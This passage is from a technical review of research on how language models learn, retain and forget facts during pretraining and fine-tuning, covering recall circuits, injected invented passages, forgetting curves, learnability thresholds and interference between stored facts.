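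Their explanation is that the training data contain many more prominent people than prominent places, so the model has to choose among more candidates. But the counts they cite measure how often the subjects and answers in their dataset occur in a text corpus, not how many prominent people or places there are. The average was about 92,000 occurrences for the location-based relations and 2,000 for the person relations. A simpler explanation is that the model had read about Canada and Ottawa far more often than about a typical film and its director.

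Frequency probably isn't the whole explanation. The athletes and sports in the dataset had the fewest occurrences of any location-based relation, about 32,000 on average, yet the model learned this relation quickly. Judging from the number of distinct names, the 12 athletes play only four sports between them, which makes guessing much easier. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to compare facts that occur equally often but have different numbers of possible answers.

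How the researchers chose their facts also affects these learning curves. They kept a fact only if the final model gave the correct first token a probability above 75%, so facts that the model learned and later lost are missing. They also chose the template for each relation by testing ten of them on the final model. A snapshot that stored a fact but could express it only in a different wording would appear to lack it. The group of facts about people contains only 47, so one more correct answer raises its accuracy by about two percentage points.

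### Did attention come first?

In the biography experiments, attention developed first and stored facts second. The OLMo-7B results can't show whether this order also holds in real pretraining, because the model had already processed 20 billion tokens by the first snapshot, and an extraction circuit could have formed before then. The number of heads with answer roles kept growing long after the model could answer most of the questions. This doesn't contradict the biography result, which concerned where heads attend, not how many contribute.

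It's also unclear how much the model knew at 20 billion tokens. The correct official language was among its ten most likely tokens for every country tested. But the dataset contains only about 12 languages, so a model could come close to this result by listing common languages after any country's name. The small models answered this way during their plateau.

The developers saved a checkpoint every 2 billion tokens from the start of training, so earlier checkpoints are available. Researchers could use them to measure how much the last position attends to the subject, and compare this with the model's accuracy on the same facts. They would also need to measure what the MLP layers store, since a layer's role doesn't show what it stores. Repeating the study on Pythia would require a different tracing method, because each Pythia layer runs its attention heads and MLP in parallel, and the flow-routes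 method can't handle parallel layers.

### Adding facts to a trained model

In *How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?*, Ou, Yao and colleagues (2025) studied how a recall circuit changes when a trained model learns new facts. They continued pretraining GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Medium, TinyLlama and Phi-1.5 on invented biographies with five attributes per person. At successive epochs (passes through the training data), they searched for the connections between components that mattered most for recalling the attributes.

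Their method estimates how much the output would change if each connection carried the signal from a different prompt. This approximates an intervention, so it is closer to causal evidence than flow routes are. They kept the highest-scoring connections, from 8,000 in GPT-2 Small to 50,000 in TinyLlama and Phi-1.5. These connections reproduced more than 70% of each model's performance on the task.

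To measure how concentrated a circuit is, they divided each connection's score by the total, which gives a share P for each one, and calculated the entropy:

H = −Σ P log P

Four equally important connections have an entropy of 2 bits. If one has 70% of the importance and the others have 10% each, the entropy is about 1.4 bits. In all four models, entropy fell quickly at first and then more slowly. The slowdown came at epoch 7 in GPT-2 Small, epoch 4 in GPT-2 Medium and epoch 1 in the other two. Ou and colleagues call the period before the slowdown formation and the period after it optimization. During optimization, the connections change less and the computations along them improve.

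They tested this interpretation on GPT-2 Small by fixing which connections the circuit could use. They took the connections from circuits at four moments (the start, just before and just after the turning point, and the end) and measured how well each set worked with the weights from every stage of training. During formation, none of the sets improved, including the one from the end. All of them improved during optimization, and the two later sets finished 54% better on average than the two earlier ones. The right connections were therefore not enough until the weights had also changed.

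Ou and colleagues also report that the middle and deeper layers learned to extract attributes before the lower layers learned to enrich the subject's representation. The biography experiments showed a similar order. However, the models Ou and colleagues studied had already learned to extract attributes from names during their original pretraining, so they could adapt existing heads to the new people. We would therefore expect extraction to appear early, whichever part of the circuit had formed first in the original run.

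The models learned new facts faster about subjects they already knew than about unfamiliar ones. They did worse on people who appeared rarely in the biographies. The researchers also tested circuits on people who appeared more or less often than the people used to find those circuits. The results suggested that the models represented the rare people poorly, and that the circuits could have handled them.

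### From frequency to stored values

Early in training, a model can also give correct answers without using the relevant facts. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* traces this with questions such as "Between France and Brazil, which country is larger?" A model that chooses the country it has seen more often will answer "France". A model that always chooses the country in a certain position will change its answer if the names are swapped. Only a model that compares the countries' areas will reliably answer "Brazil".

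At each checkpoint, the researchers used a regression to predict the model's choices from how often each entity had appeared in the training data so far, its position in the prompt, and the true values. They then removed one predictor at a time and measured how much worse the predictions became.

The researchers first trained 163-million-parameter models on ordinary text mixed with varying amounts of text stating correct comparisons. When these statements made up 0.1% of the training data, the models relied first on frequency, then on position and finally on the true values. At 0.01% or less, they never reached the last stage. At 1%, they skipped the position stage. In one run at 1%, the researchers left a fifth of the country pairs out of the comparison statements. The true values predicted the model's choices on those pairs about as well as on the others, so the model hadn't simply memorized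 the comparisons.

They then examined OLMo-2 models, whose training data had no added comparison statements. The 32-billion-parameter model began to use countries' areas in comparisons after about 400 billion tokens, and the 13-billion-parameter model after about 1 trillion. The models with 1 and 7 billion parameters never did, even after about 4 trillion. These token counts show when a model starts to use areas this way, not when it stores them. A model may be able to state Brazil's area much earlier, and the smaller models may have stored some areas that they can't compare.

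The frequency stage was already under way at the first public checkpoints, so the researchers repeated the first 1,000 updates of the 1-billion-parameter model's training. In seven of the nine tasks, frequency was the best predictor from the first measurement, at update 200. The recall circuit in OLMo-7B could similarly have begun to form well before the first snapshot Hakimi and colleagues examined.

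### Knowledge that varies from year to year

Researchers can also use checkpoints to identify which kinds of knowledge a model acquires late. Counting how often a fact appears in the training data is difficult because a search for one wording misses the others. *What Improves During Pretraining?* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses eight point-in-time models with 4 billion parameters, each trained on web pages collected in a different year from 2017 to 2024. If a piece of knowledge is equally common on the web every year, all eight models should predict it about equally well.

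For each of 16,239 multiple-choice questions, Su and colleagues measured every yearly model's loss on the question and its correct answer. They divided the standard deviation of the eight losses by their mean to get a temporal variability score. They checked the measure on small synthetic models by changing how the evidence for an answer was spread over time, without changing the total amount. Uneven evidence raised the average score from 0.23 to 0.35.

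They then divided the questions into three groups by score and followed six other models through pretraining. At the earliest Pythia and OLMo checkpoints, accuracy was about the same on the groups with the highest and lowest scores. By the end of training, accuracy was higher on the high-variability group in 34 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark. The average lead was 7.3 points, on a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is perfect accuracy.

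Much of this lead reflects how difficult the questions are. The score divides by mean loss, so if two questions have the same spread, the more predictable one scores higher. Adjusting for mean loss reduced the lead to 3.7 points, and also adjusting for how well the yearly models could answer the questions reduced it to 1.4. The pattern was more robust on ARC and MMLU, two benchmarks of science and academic knowledge, where the lead was still 6.9 points after adjusting for mean loss.

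Su and colleagues also compared the score with a direct count of short phrases ending in the correct answer, using a sample of OLMo-7B's training data. Between 83 billion and 2.5 trillion tokens of training, the model's preference for the correct answer grew more on questions with rare answers. Answer frequency predicted this growth much better than temporal variability did, but it accounted for only about 2% of the variation between questions. Temporal variability added about 0.1%.

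## What one exposure to a fact does, and how the gain fades

Chang and colleagues inserted passages about invented entities into the pretraining data of OLMo models and tested the models after every update, because comparing checkpoints can't isolate the effect of a single exposure.

### The injected passages

They had GPT-4 write 120 passages modelled on Wikipedia articles, all about things that don't exist. For each passage they prepared 15 sentences with the ending removed, which makes 1,800 tests, or probes. There are five probes of each of three kinds per passage:

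- Memorization probes repeat a sentence from the passage word for word. One describes a political reform on Mars, which the model should say took place under "Zorgon's leadership".
- Semantic probes paraphrase the same sentence and keep its ending.
- Composition probes require the model to combine several sentences. One asks which of Mars's moons the government reached a historic agreement with (Deimos).

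Mars has only two moons, so a model could guess the last answer without reading the passage. This does little harm, because the experiment measures how much the probability of an ending changes, not whether the model gets it right.

Chang and colleagues divided the passages into three groups of 40. The model saw the first group once. It saw the second group ten times in identical wording, with 100 updates between exposures, and the third group ten times at the same intervals but in different wording. Each passage filled the start of one of the 2,048 sequences in a batch, so it supplied only a small part of the training signal for that update. After the last exposures, the model trained on ordinary text for about 1,500 more updates.

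The researchers ran this experiment on OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, starting from checkpoints taken after about 170 billion, 500 billion and 1.5 trillion tokens of training. After the last exposures, every run continued on the same ordinary text, which none of the checkpoints had been trained on.

### Effectivity and retainability

A passage continues to influence the model's weights for several updates after an exposure, because OLMo's optimizer moves them along a running average of recent gradients. Chang and colleagues therefore look for the highest log probability within 50 updates of the exposure. By then, the passage's contribution to the running average has fallen to about 0.5% of its original value.

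If ℓ is the log probability of the missing ending, the effectivity of an exposure is

effectivity = ℓ(peak after the exposure) − ℓ(just before the exposure)

Retainability is the share of the total gain that is left t updates after the last peak:

R(t) = [ℓ(t updates after the last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)] / [ℓ(last peak) − ℓ(before the first exposure)]

Suppose a model sees a passage once, and the log probability of an ending rises from −8 to −5, then falls back to −6.5. The effectivity is 3 and the retainability is 1.5/3, or 50%. With natural logarithms, the probability rises from 0.03% to 0.67%, then falls to 0.15%. The model has kept half of its gain in log probability but less than 20% of its gain in probability.

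These definitions make both the gain and the loss look somewhat larger than they are. Log probabilities fluctuate from one update to the next, and the highest of 50 values tends to be above the typical value, so some drop after the peak would appear even if the model forgot nothing. The researchers also didn't test whether the model could produce the endings itself, so a large effectivity doesn't mean it could answer a question about the passage.

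### A jump after each exposure

In the 7-billion-parameter model, the log probability of the endings rose sharply after each exposure. It fell while the model trained on other text, but part of each gain remained at the next exposure, so the gains added up over the ten exposures. Chang and colleagues saw this at all three checkpoints and with all three kinds of probe. The jumps were largest for memorization probes and smallest for composition probes. When the wording varied between exposures, the gap between memorization and semantic probes almost disappeared.

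The first exposure to a passage had the largest effect, and later exposures had effects roughly equal to one another. This comparison excludes exposures that did not raise the log probability.

Jumps from the same text were also larger in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one, even when both started from the same learning rate. The smaller model's log probabilities swung much more widely at its earliest checkpoint than at later ones. Chang and colleagues suggest that a model may need a certain amount of pretraining before it can acquire facts steadily, and that smaller models may need more.

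### The forgetting curve

After the last exposure, retainability fell quickly at first and then more slowly. Plotted against the logarithm of the number of updates, it followed a nearly straight line:

R(t₂) − R(t₁) ≈ −a · log(t₂ / t₁)

The decay constant, a, measures how steep the line is. Each time the number of updates grows by a given factor, the model loses the same share of its original gain. The line accounted for more than 80% of the variation for memorization and semantic probes, and more than 65% for composition probes.

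The formula omits the base of the logarithm, but it must be ten. The base matters because, if a = 0.21 and R is 1 after one update, the line reaches zero at about 58,000 updates in base ten but at about 117 in base e. An appendix to the paper gives the points where the lines reach zero as logarithms of the number of tokens, with values around 11. That is 100 billion tokens in base ten, but only about 60,000 in base e, which is less than 2% of a single batch of 4.2 million.

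These are the decay constants for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Wording of the ten exposures | Probe | 170 billion tokens | 500 billion tokens | 1.5 trillion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical | Memorization | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Identical | Semantic | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Identical | Composition | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.16 |
| Varied | Memorization | 0.20 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| Varied | Semantic | 0.20 | 0.23 | 0.21 |
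| Varied | Composition | 0.14 | 0.15 | 0.19 |

Gains on composition probes were the smallest but usually faded most slowly. The last checkpoint had lower decay constants for identical wording, but the learning rate had fallen by then, so each update changed the weights less. When Chang and colleagues trained all three checkpoints at the same constant learning rate, the last one no longer had consistently lower constants. The lower constants therefore don't show that a model retains facts better after more training.

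For memorization with varied wording at 500 billion tokens, the constant is 0.21, so the line is R(t) ≈ 1 − 0.21 log₁₀ t. The model keeps 79% of its gain after 10 updates, 58% after 100 and 37% after 1,000. It loses as much between updates 100 and 1,000 as between updates 10 and 100.

The preprint calls this relationship a power law, but that isn't what the formula describes. A power law has the form R(t) = c·t⁻ᵇ, which gives a straight line only if both axes are logarithmic, and it never reaches zero. (In the abstract of the conference version, Chang and colleagues dropped the term and wrote only that models "undergo forgetting".) The next table compares the line with a power law chosen to match it at 10 and 1,000 updates:

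| Updates since the last peak | Line in log t | Power law |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 79% | 79% |
| 100 | 58% | 54% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 37% |
| 10,000 | 16% | 25% |
| 56,000 | 0% | 19% |

The experiment covered only about the first 1,500 updates, and the two curves differ by at most about four percentage points from update 10 to the end. A good fit over this range is therefore weak evidence about whether the model eventually loses the whole gain.

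In *Memorization Without Overfitting*, Tirumala, Markosyan and colleagues (2022) tracked how language models forget memorized training text. The forgetting curves levelled off at a lower limit, called the forgetting baseline, which was higher in larger models. Because the study used memorized text rather than invented facts, this baseline can't be read as a value of R. But the levelling off is a reason to doubt that the straight line continues to zero.

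### Identical and varied wording

Repeating a passage word for word produced larger jumps than varying its wording, both on memorization probes and on others. The model then lost more of the gain from exact repetition. By the 2,000th update, about 1,000 updates after the last exposure, the repeated and reworded passages had reached similar levels.

The jump on memorization probes is larger with identical wording because the model trains on the exact test sentence ten times, compared with once at most when the wording varies. Each update also depends partly on the particular words and their order, and partly on what they say. Ten copies of a passage reinforce both parts, while ten paraphrases reinforce mainly the content they share.

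The part tied to the wording may also be easier to undo, because ordinary text continues the same phrases in many other ways. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) offers some support. In the Pythia models, the updates that would help a model memorize a duplicated sequence conflicted with the influence of other training data. This conflict caused forgetting, which the paper concludes is why such sequences need many repetitions. But the paper compares duplicated sequences with rare ones, not with paraphrases, so it doesn't directly test the explanation. Chang and colleagues didn't test a cause either.

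The difference in forgetting is also less consistent than the paper's abstract suggests. In the main table, seven of the nine decay constants are higher for identical wording, one is the same and one is lower. At 500 billion tokens, the 1-billion-parameter model forgot faster with *varied* wording on memorization and semantic probes. In the runs with a batch size of 128, the difference largely disappeared. In the larger model under its normal training conditions, gains from identical wording do seem to fade faster than gains from varied wording, but this may not be true in general.

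### The learnability threshold

If the gain from one exposure to a fact fades completely before the next, the gains can't accumulate. Chang and colleagues therefore propose a learnability threshold, an interval between exposures beyond which a model never learns the fact, however long it trains. They use this threshold to explain why models acquire so few facts about rarely mentioned subjects.

To find the threshold, we set the line to zero. If R(t) = c − a log₁₀ t, then

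τ = 10^(c/a)

For the constant of 0.21, where c is about 1, the appendix gives a threshold of 10^11.37 tokens, or about 234 billion (56,000 updates). In a run of 2.5 trillion tokens, a fact would need to appear about 11 times at regular intervals to keep the gaps between appearances below this threshold.

Because a is in the denominator of an exponent, small changes in it have large effects. With c = 1, raising a from 0.20 to 0.25 reduces the number of updates from 100,000 to 10,000. Across all conditions for the 7-billion-parameter model, the predicted thresholds range from about 72 billion to 1.1 trillion tokens.

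All these values are extrapolations. The 56,000 updates in the example are about 37 times as many as the researchers observed after the last exposure. If the curve were a power law, or levelled off, there would be no threshold of this kind. The decay constants come from passages that the model had just seen ten times within about 900 updates, and a fact near the threshold would not have been repeated so often in so short a time. Chang and colleagues also expect the true threshold to vary with the type of fact.

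Even if the line did reach zero, the threshold wouldn't be a sharp boundary between facts that a model learns and facts that it doesn't. Suppose that every exposure adds the same gain, g, and that the model always loses the share given by the line before the next exposure, T updates later. Just after exposure n, the accumulated gain is

Gₙ = g + R(T) · Gₙ₋₁

If T is longer than the threshold, R(T) is zero and the gain never exceeds g. If T is shorter, the gain approaches g / (1 − R(T)). With a = 0.21, this limit is 2.4g for a fact that appears every 100 updates, 1.6g for one that appears every 1,000 and 1.2g for one that appears every 10,000. Although an interval of 10,000 updates is well below the threshold, its limit is only about a fifth higher than the maximum gain for intervals above the threshold.

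In this simplified model, the gain also reaches a ceiling that depends on how often the fact appears, and more training doesn't raise it. A fact within the threshold therefore won't necessarily become probable enough for the language model to produce it. The gain could grow further if the language model forgot more slowly with each additional exposure. That is plausible, but Chang and colleagues report only how the jumps change with the number of exposures, not how the rate of forgetting does.

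### Smaller batches

Chang and colleagues also repeated the experiment with 128 sequences per batch instead of 2,048. Jumps were generally larger, as expected when a passage makes up 16 times as much of the batch, but the gains usually faded faster. For memorization with varied wording at 500 billion tokens, the decay constant rose from 0.21 to 0.31, and the predicted threshold fell from 234 billion tokens to about 2.8 billion, a factor of 85.

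Most of that factor comes from the unit of measurement. A smaller batch contains 16 times fewer tokens, so the model makes 16 times as many updates on the same amount of text. The threshold measured in updates falls only from about 56,000 to 10,500, a factor of about five. Tokens are still the relevant unit for a real corpus, because a fact that appears once every 10 billion tokens does so at any batch size. Smaller batches put more updates between its appearances, and each update can weaken what the model has learned.

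These results don't establish that large batches are better in themselves. The researchers tested only two batch sizes and used the same learning rate for both. Developers usually lower the rate for smaller batches, which would slow both learning and forgetting. The researchers also reset the optimizer for these runs, which made training unstable at first. However, the constant-rate runs kept the optimizer state and produced similar decay constants with the same small batches.

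### Whether models get better at learning facts

In Chang and colleagues' experiment, effectivity was no higher at 1.5 trillion tokens than at 170 billion. The 7-billion-parameter model's learning rate fell from 0.00028 to 0.00010 between these checkpoints, which could have hidden an improvement, but effectivity also didn't rise in runs at a constant rate of about 0.0002. This lack of improvement contrasts with the idea that a model that already knows a lot might learn new facts more easily because it has more to relate them to. Ou and colleagues did find that models learned new facts faster about familiar subjects.

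Chang and colleagues infer that more data helps mainly because the model encounters a wider range of facts more often, not because it learns better from each encounter.

*Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition* (Kim et al., 2024) reports that models become worse at acquiring new knowledge as pretraining goes on. The paper links this to a decline in knowledge entropy, its term for how widely a model draws on the memories in its weights. A model with low knowledge entropy relies on fewer of them.

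Zucchet and colleagues report the opposite trend in an appendix to their study of biographies. They divided 64,000 invented people into groups and trained a small model on one group after another. Each new group was easier to learn than the last, until the falling learning rate slowed changes to the weights. They attribute the gains to improving attention patterns, which transfer from one group to the next. The benefit of earlier training weakened when they changed groups many times while the learning rate was high.

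The improvement in Zucchet and colleagues' biography experiments probably belongs to a much earlier stage of training than Chang and colleagues' OLMo experiments cover. Zucchet and colleagues tracked the attribute loss on each new group in a model they trained from scratch, whereas Chang and colleagues measured the jump after an exposure in models that had already read about 170 billion tokens or more. A model can learn new people faster once it has built its recall circuit. OLMo-7B could already supply most of the place-related facts in Hakimi and colleagues' test by 104 billion tokens, so it must have had a working circuit before the first checkpoint that Chang and colleagues used. They note that they didn't study very early training.

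A decline like the one Kim and colleagues report could occur even if effectivity stays constant, because effectivity measures only the jump after an exposure. What a model has learned by the end of a training run also depends on how much it loses between exposures. The constant-rate runs give a hint of this, since the decay constant for memorization with varied wording rose from 0.29 at the first checkpoint to 0.33 at the last. For composition probes, however, it fell from 0.30 to 0.22. Measuring both the jump and the gain over a whole run on the same checkpoints, at several learning rates, would settle much of the dispute.

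### Scheduling reviews

If gains fade along a logarithmic curve, a review could be most useful just before a model loses too much of what it learned. Flashcard programs apply this idea to people by waiting longer after each successful review. In *When to Review*, Atreya, Batra and colleagues (2026) applied one such scheduling method, SuperMemo-2, to continued pretraining, in which developers train an existing model on new text.

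Their scheduler keeps a record for every training example. Each time an example is used, the scheduler scores how well the model remembers it, based on the model's loss before the update. An example with a low score is due again at the next update. If an example scores 4 out of 5 each time, its successive intervals are 1, 6, 15, 38 and 95 updates. Higher scores make the later intervals longer. These are minimum waiting times because each batch has room for only some of the examples that are due. More than 60,000 Wikipedia examples were all due within the first few updates, so many must have waited far longer than scheduled.

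The researchers trained two models on text from a newer version of Wikipedia, then asked 500 multiple-choice questions about the older version. Three of the methods reserved a nominal 20% of each batch for old text. They differed in how they chose the examples: at random, by highest loss, or according to the schedule. The percentages of correct answers about old text were:

| Method | TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) | Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) |
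|---|---|---|
| Before the update | 54.3 | 50.2 |
| New text only | 11.7 | 43.0 |
| Old text chosen at random | 25.2 | 46.2 |
| Old text with the highest loss | 27.4 | Not tested |
| Scheduled reviews | 49.0 | 51.6 |

The comparison with the highest-loss method shows that simply practising the hardest examples doesn't explain the scheduler's advantage in TinyLlama. That method did score best on questions about new text, at 38.8%, so it favoured learning over retention. In the larger model, scheduling beat random choice by only 5.4 points. This difference is less certain, because with 500 questions each score has a standard error of about 2 points.

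The TinyLlama scores are also hard to interpret as a measure of stored facts. The questions follow MMLU's four-option format, so a model that has forgotten the facts should still score about 25% by guessing. But the model scored 11.7% after training on new text only, and 13.1% on questions about new text before the update. Scores this low suggest that the model often failed to answer in the required form, so scheduled reviews may have preserved both its knowledge of the answers and its ability to handle the questions.

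Atreya and colleagues changed the gaps between exposures, but they also changed which examples the model saw and how often. Their experiment supports choosing reviews individually, but it doesn't show whether the gain from a fixed number of exposures to a fact lasts longer when they are spread out. The injection method could test this by showing the model one group of invented passages ten times at intervals of 10 updates and another group ten times at intervals of 1,000 updates, then measuring both at equal times after the last exposure.

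## Why learning new facts damages old ones

A model's recall of a fact weakens as it trains on other text, because the same weights are used for many facts. Updating those weights to learn one fact also changes the model's output for others.

The linear associative memory shows how large this side effect can be. Suppose that a model learns a new fact whose key, k_b, has length 1. One step of gradient descent changes the matrix W by

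ΔW = −η δ_b k_bᵀ

where δ_b is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output, and η is the learning rate. If k_a is the key of an old fact, the output for that fact changes by

ΔW k_a = −η (k_b · k_a) δ_b

Learning a new fact moves the output for an old fact in the same direction as the output for the new one, scaled by the similarity of their keys. With random keys in 1,000 dimensions, the old output moves only about 3% as far as the new one. Over 1,000 new facts, these random shifts mostly cancel, and together they move the old output about as far as one new fact moves its own. But if the keys have a similarity of 0.5 and the new facts all push in the same direction, 1,000 of them could move every old output 500 times as far as one new fact moves its own.

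After a model learns new facts, it may get an old one wrong because it has lost the fact itself or only access to it. If it has lost the fact that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, its weights no longer favour Ottawa over other capitals when the prompt names Canada. If it has lost only access, the weights still favour Ottawa over other capitals, but something else affects the output more strongly. The model can relearn a lost fact only from data, but it can regain access without seeing the fact again.

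### Old people disappear before new ones are learned

Most experiments on this damage use fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. Zucchet and colleagues took a small model that had learned the biographies of 64,000 invented people and fine-tuned it on new people only. Within the first few hundred updates, its loss on the old people's attributes rose sharply, while it had learned very little about the new people. The damage was worse when there were more new people. With longer training, the model did begin to learn about the new people.

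The loss overstates how much the model forgot. It rose almost to the no-knowledge baseline, but the model still got some of the old people's attributes right. When fine-tuning began, the model was overconfident about the new people. Zucchet and colleagues argue that correcting this takes many updates, during which the model's old knowledge degrades.

Mixing old biographies into the new data, which researchers call replay, helped the model recover what it had lost. According to the paper's main text, replay also reduced the initial drop, but according to a figure caption, it didn't.

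A control experiment suggests that the unfamiliar people caused the damage, not the restart of training. Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on facts about 128,000 people, 8,000 of whom appeared much more often than the rest. The model recalled about half of the attributes of the other 120,000. Fine-tuning it on those 120,000 raised that share to nearly 70%, without the rapid collapse that new people had caused.

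Learning about new people could do this damage by disrupting the attention that retrieves facts or by overwriting the stored facts. The first explanation is unlikely because average attention to names and the words around them barely changed during fine-tuning. To test the second, the researchers trained an attention-free MLP with one hidden layer to match 8,192 random keys with 30 possible answers. When they fine-tuned it on new pairs, it showed the same early collapse and slow learning. Interference between stored associations is therefore enough to produce the effect. The toy model can't show which weights are responsible in a transformer, where attention heads can also store facts.

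### Combining old and new weights

A more direct way to locate old memories is to put old weights back into a model that has forgotten. Nguyen, Norman and Reddy (2026) did this in *Meta-memorization and memorization scaling laws in transformers*, using one-layer transformers trained to memorize random sequences of 100 binary digits. After 40,000 updates, they replaced all 100,000 sequences with new ones and trained for another 40,000 updates. The models then recalled many of the new sequences but had forgotten the original set.

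The researchers then combined the MLP weights from just before the switch with the attention weights from the end of training. Without further training, this hybrid predicted the original sequences better than chance. The old MLP weights therefore contained at least some information about those sequences, and the new attention weights could still supply input that the old MLP could use.

This result agrees with the stable attention patterns in the biography experiments. After the switch, the models also learned the new sequences faster than the first set, as expected if attention had learned a general way to represent sequences. But recall that is better than chance can still be far from complete. Ruling out that the attention weights also held part of the original set would require testing the opposite hybrid, with old attention and a new MLP. The task also tests only memorization, since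 random digits have no subjects, relations or alternative wordings.

### Forgetting that reverses itself

When Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on successive groups of people at low learning rates, performance on an old group sometimes improved after the initial drop, even though the model didn't see that group again. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* studies this kind of recovery as a case of spurious forgetting, in which the model appears to have lost knowledge that is still in its weights.

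The researchers divided the possible values of each attribute into two halves. They trained a transformer without MLP layers on facts about 2,000 people whose attributes came from the first half (group A) and 2,000 whose attributes came from the second (group B). Then they fine-tuned it on facts about 500 new people, without repeating the old facts. When the new people's attributes came from both halves, recall of both old groups declined slowly and steadily.

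When the new people's attributes came only from the second half, group B was mostly unharmed at first, but recall of group A fell to 12% after about 50 updates. It then partly recovered, although the training data contained nobody from group A, and later began to decline slowly.

Even at the lowest point, the model ranked the correct answer first among the values in that answer's half for 86% of group A's facts. Most of its errors came from ranking a value from the other half above the correct answer, so the model had lost access to these facts but kept most of their content.

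The paper attributes the collapse to a shared shift in the vectors from which the model computes its answers. The keys for facts about hometowns, for example, have a large part in common because the questions are so similar. Since all the new answers come from the second half, the early updates also push in a common direction. The vectors for old facts all shift in that direction too. This preserves most of the differences between them but raises the scores of second-half answers for everyone, including people in group A.

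This shared push acts much faster than the model learns individual facts. In the paper's simplest model, with 128 new facts and a key similarity of about 0.5, the part the errors have in common enters every vector with a weight of 0.5. The error on a single new fact enters that fact's own vector with a weight of only 1/128, 64 times smaller. Old facts can therefore become inaccessible well before the model has learned the new ones.

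Recovery of the old facts depends on normalization, a step that rescales each vector to a fixed length before the model computes its scores. If the part specific to a person has length 1, and the model adds a shift of length 3 at right angles to it, rescaling the total to length 1 shrinks the specific part to 0.32. At first this helps with the new people, because their specific parts strongly favor wrong answers. Once the model has learned the correct answers, the shift weakens those too, so gradient descent reduces the shift, which also makes the old facts accessible again.

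If s is the length of the shift and σ is the length of the specific part, then, apart from a positive factor,

rate of change of s = σ γ_shared − s γ_individual

Here γ_shared measures how much the common direction favours the correct answers for the new facts, and γ_individual measures the same for the specific parts. At first γ_shared is positive and γ_individual is negative, so both terms make the shift grow. After the predictions move to the right half, γ_shared is close to zero, and the shift starts to shrink when γ_individual becomes positive.

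In the simplest model, the researchers could test each condition separately. Forgetting was only gradual when the keys were less similar or when the new answers came from the whole range. The collapse was permanent without normalization.

They also tested the explanation in the transformer by subtracting the average change in the old facts' scores. This removed the collapse and left only the slow decline, which comes from changes specific to each fact. These changes accumulate as the model learns, and normalization doesn't reverse them. The model therefore temporarily lost access to many facts at once while gradually losing the content of individual ones.

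In the biography experiments, the attention weights were affected even though the attention patterns stayed stable. In the transformer without MLP layers, the matrices that determine what each head copies and writes accounted for 84% of the shift, and those that determine where it attends for only 11%. In a version with MLP layers, the shift was split about evenly between the MLP weights and the copying and writing matrices. A model can therefore attend to the same tokens as before and still write something different into the residual stream.

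The shared shift may not explain all of the collapse Zucchet and colleagues observed. They generated the new people the same way as the old ones, so the new answers weren't concentrated in one part of the range. In the later study, this condition produced a slow decline instead of a collapse. The model in the earlier study had learned 16 times as many people, which may have made it more vulnerable to changes specific to individual facts, but neither study tested this.

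### Restoring facts in a pretrained model

The same researchers fine-tuned OLMo 2 1B, a pretrained model with about a billion parameters, and tracked its recall of 422 real facts. In one set of runs, the new facts were about invented people with randomly assigned employers, birthplaces, citizenships and languages. In the other, the new facts linked real products to manufacturers that the model didn't already know. No new answer began with the same token as an old answer.

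Old facts became harder to recall in both cases, but recall recovered only in the runs with invented people. The paper attributes the difference to how much a subject reveals about its answer. An invented name gives no clue to the person's employer, so the model has to learn each fact individually. But a product narrows down the possible answers, since a car probably comes from a carmaker. γ_shared in the equation above then stays positive, and training doesn't push the model to undo the shift. This explanation is still tentative because the two sets of facts also differ in other ways.

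The researchers then tried to remove the shift from the weights. They subtracted the weights before fine-tuning from the weights after it, which gives one update for each matrix. Any such update is a sum of simpler matrices, each of which writes in a single direction. They removed the largest of these from each of 112 updates and tested the edited model. The percentages of facts recalled were:

| New facts | Updates | Old facts, unedited | Old facts, edited | New facts, unedited | New facts, edited |
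|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 90 | 40 |
| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 100 | 66 |

Recall of the old facts was 87% before fine-tuning. Removing a specific direction from the model restored much of the recall it had lost, even in the product runs, where further training never did. Removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. Much of the apparent loss was therefore a failure to retrieve facts that the model still stored.

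The edit also reduced recall of the new facts, because the removed direction carried part of what the model had learned about them. To check whether the edit had simply undone some of the fine-tuning, the researchers compared edited and unedited models that recalled the same share of new facts. In the product runs, when both recalled 34% of the new facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old ones and the unedited model 73%, so the edit did more than return the model to an earlier point in training.

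Preventing the shift from the start may not protect old facts in the long run. Blocking the shared direction at every update in the simplest model prevented the collapse, but the slow, fact-specific damage continued. After 5,000 updates, recall of the old facts was 45%, compared with 51% without the intervention.

### The form of later training

The damage to old facts also depends on how researchers present the new ones. In *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) taught a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters invented facts one at a time. One concerned Zorvathine, a metal that melts when cooled below −10 °C. For each fact, they trained a small set of additional weights and merged it into the model before moving on to the next.

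They compared two kinds of training data. Repeated statements gave the same sentence again and again in two fixed formats. Varied examples expressed a fact in 24 ways, including paraphrases, questions with answers, and consequences in particular situations. To separate the effect of the original training from that of later training, the researchers wrote each of 24 original facts into a separate copy of the model, then added the same ten later facts. They repeated this with three random seeds. Afterwards, the models answered these percentages of questions about the original facts correctly:

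| Training on the original fact | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0 | 47.8 |
| Varied examples | 7.8 | 44.2 |

Using varied examples to teach later facts raised retention of earlier ones by 37.6 percentage points on average (95% confidence interval 28.9 to 46.3). Changing how the earlier facts were taught made no clear difference, so their retention depended mostly on the later training.

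In a separate experiment, O'Neill and colleagues taught the model twenty facts in sequence. When they used repeated statements throughout, they found 54 cases, counted across facts and seeds, in which the model could no longer answer any question about an earlier fact. Yet a statement of the forgotten fact typically kept 69% of the log probability it had gained when the model learned it. Of the wrong answers, 68.8% contained content from a fact taught later.

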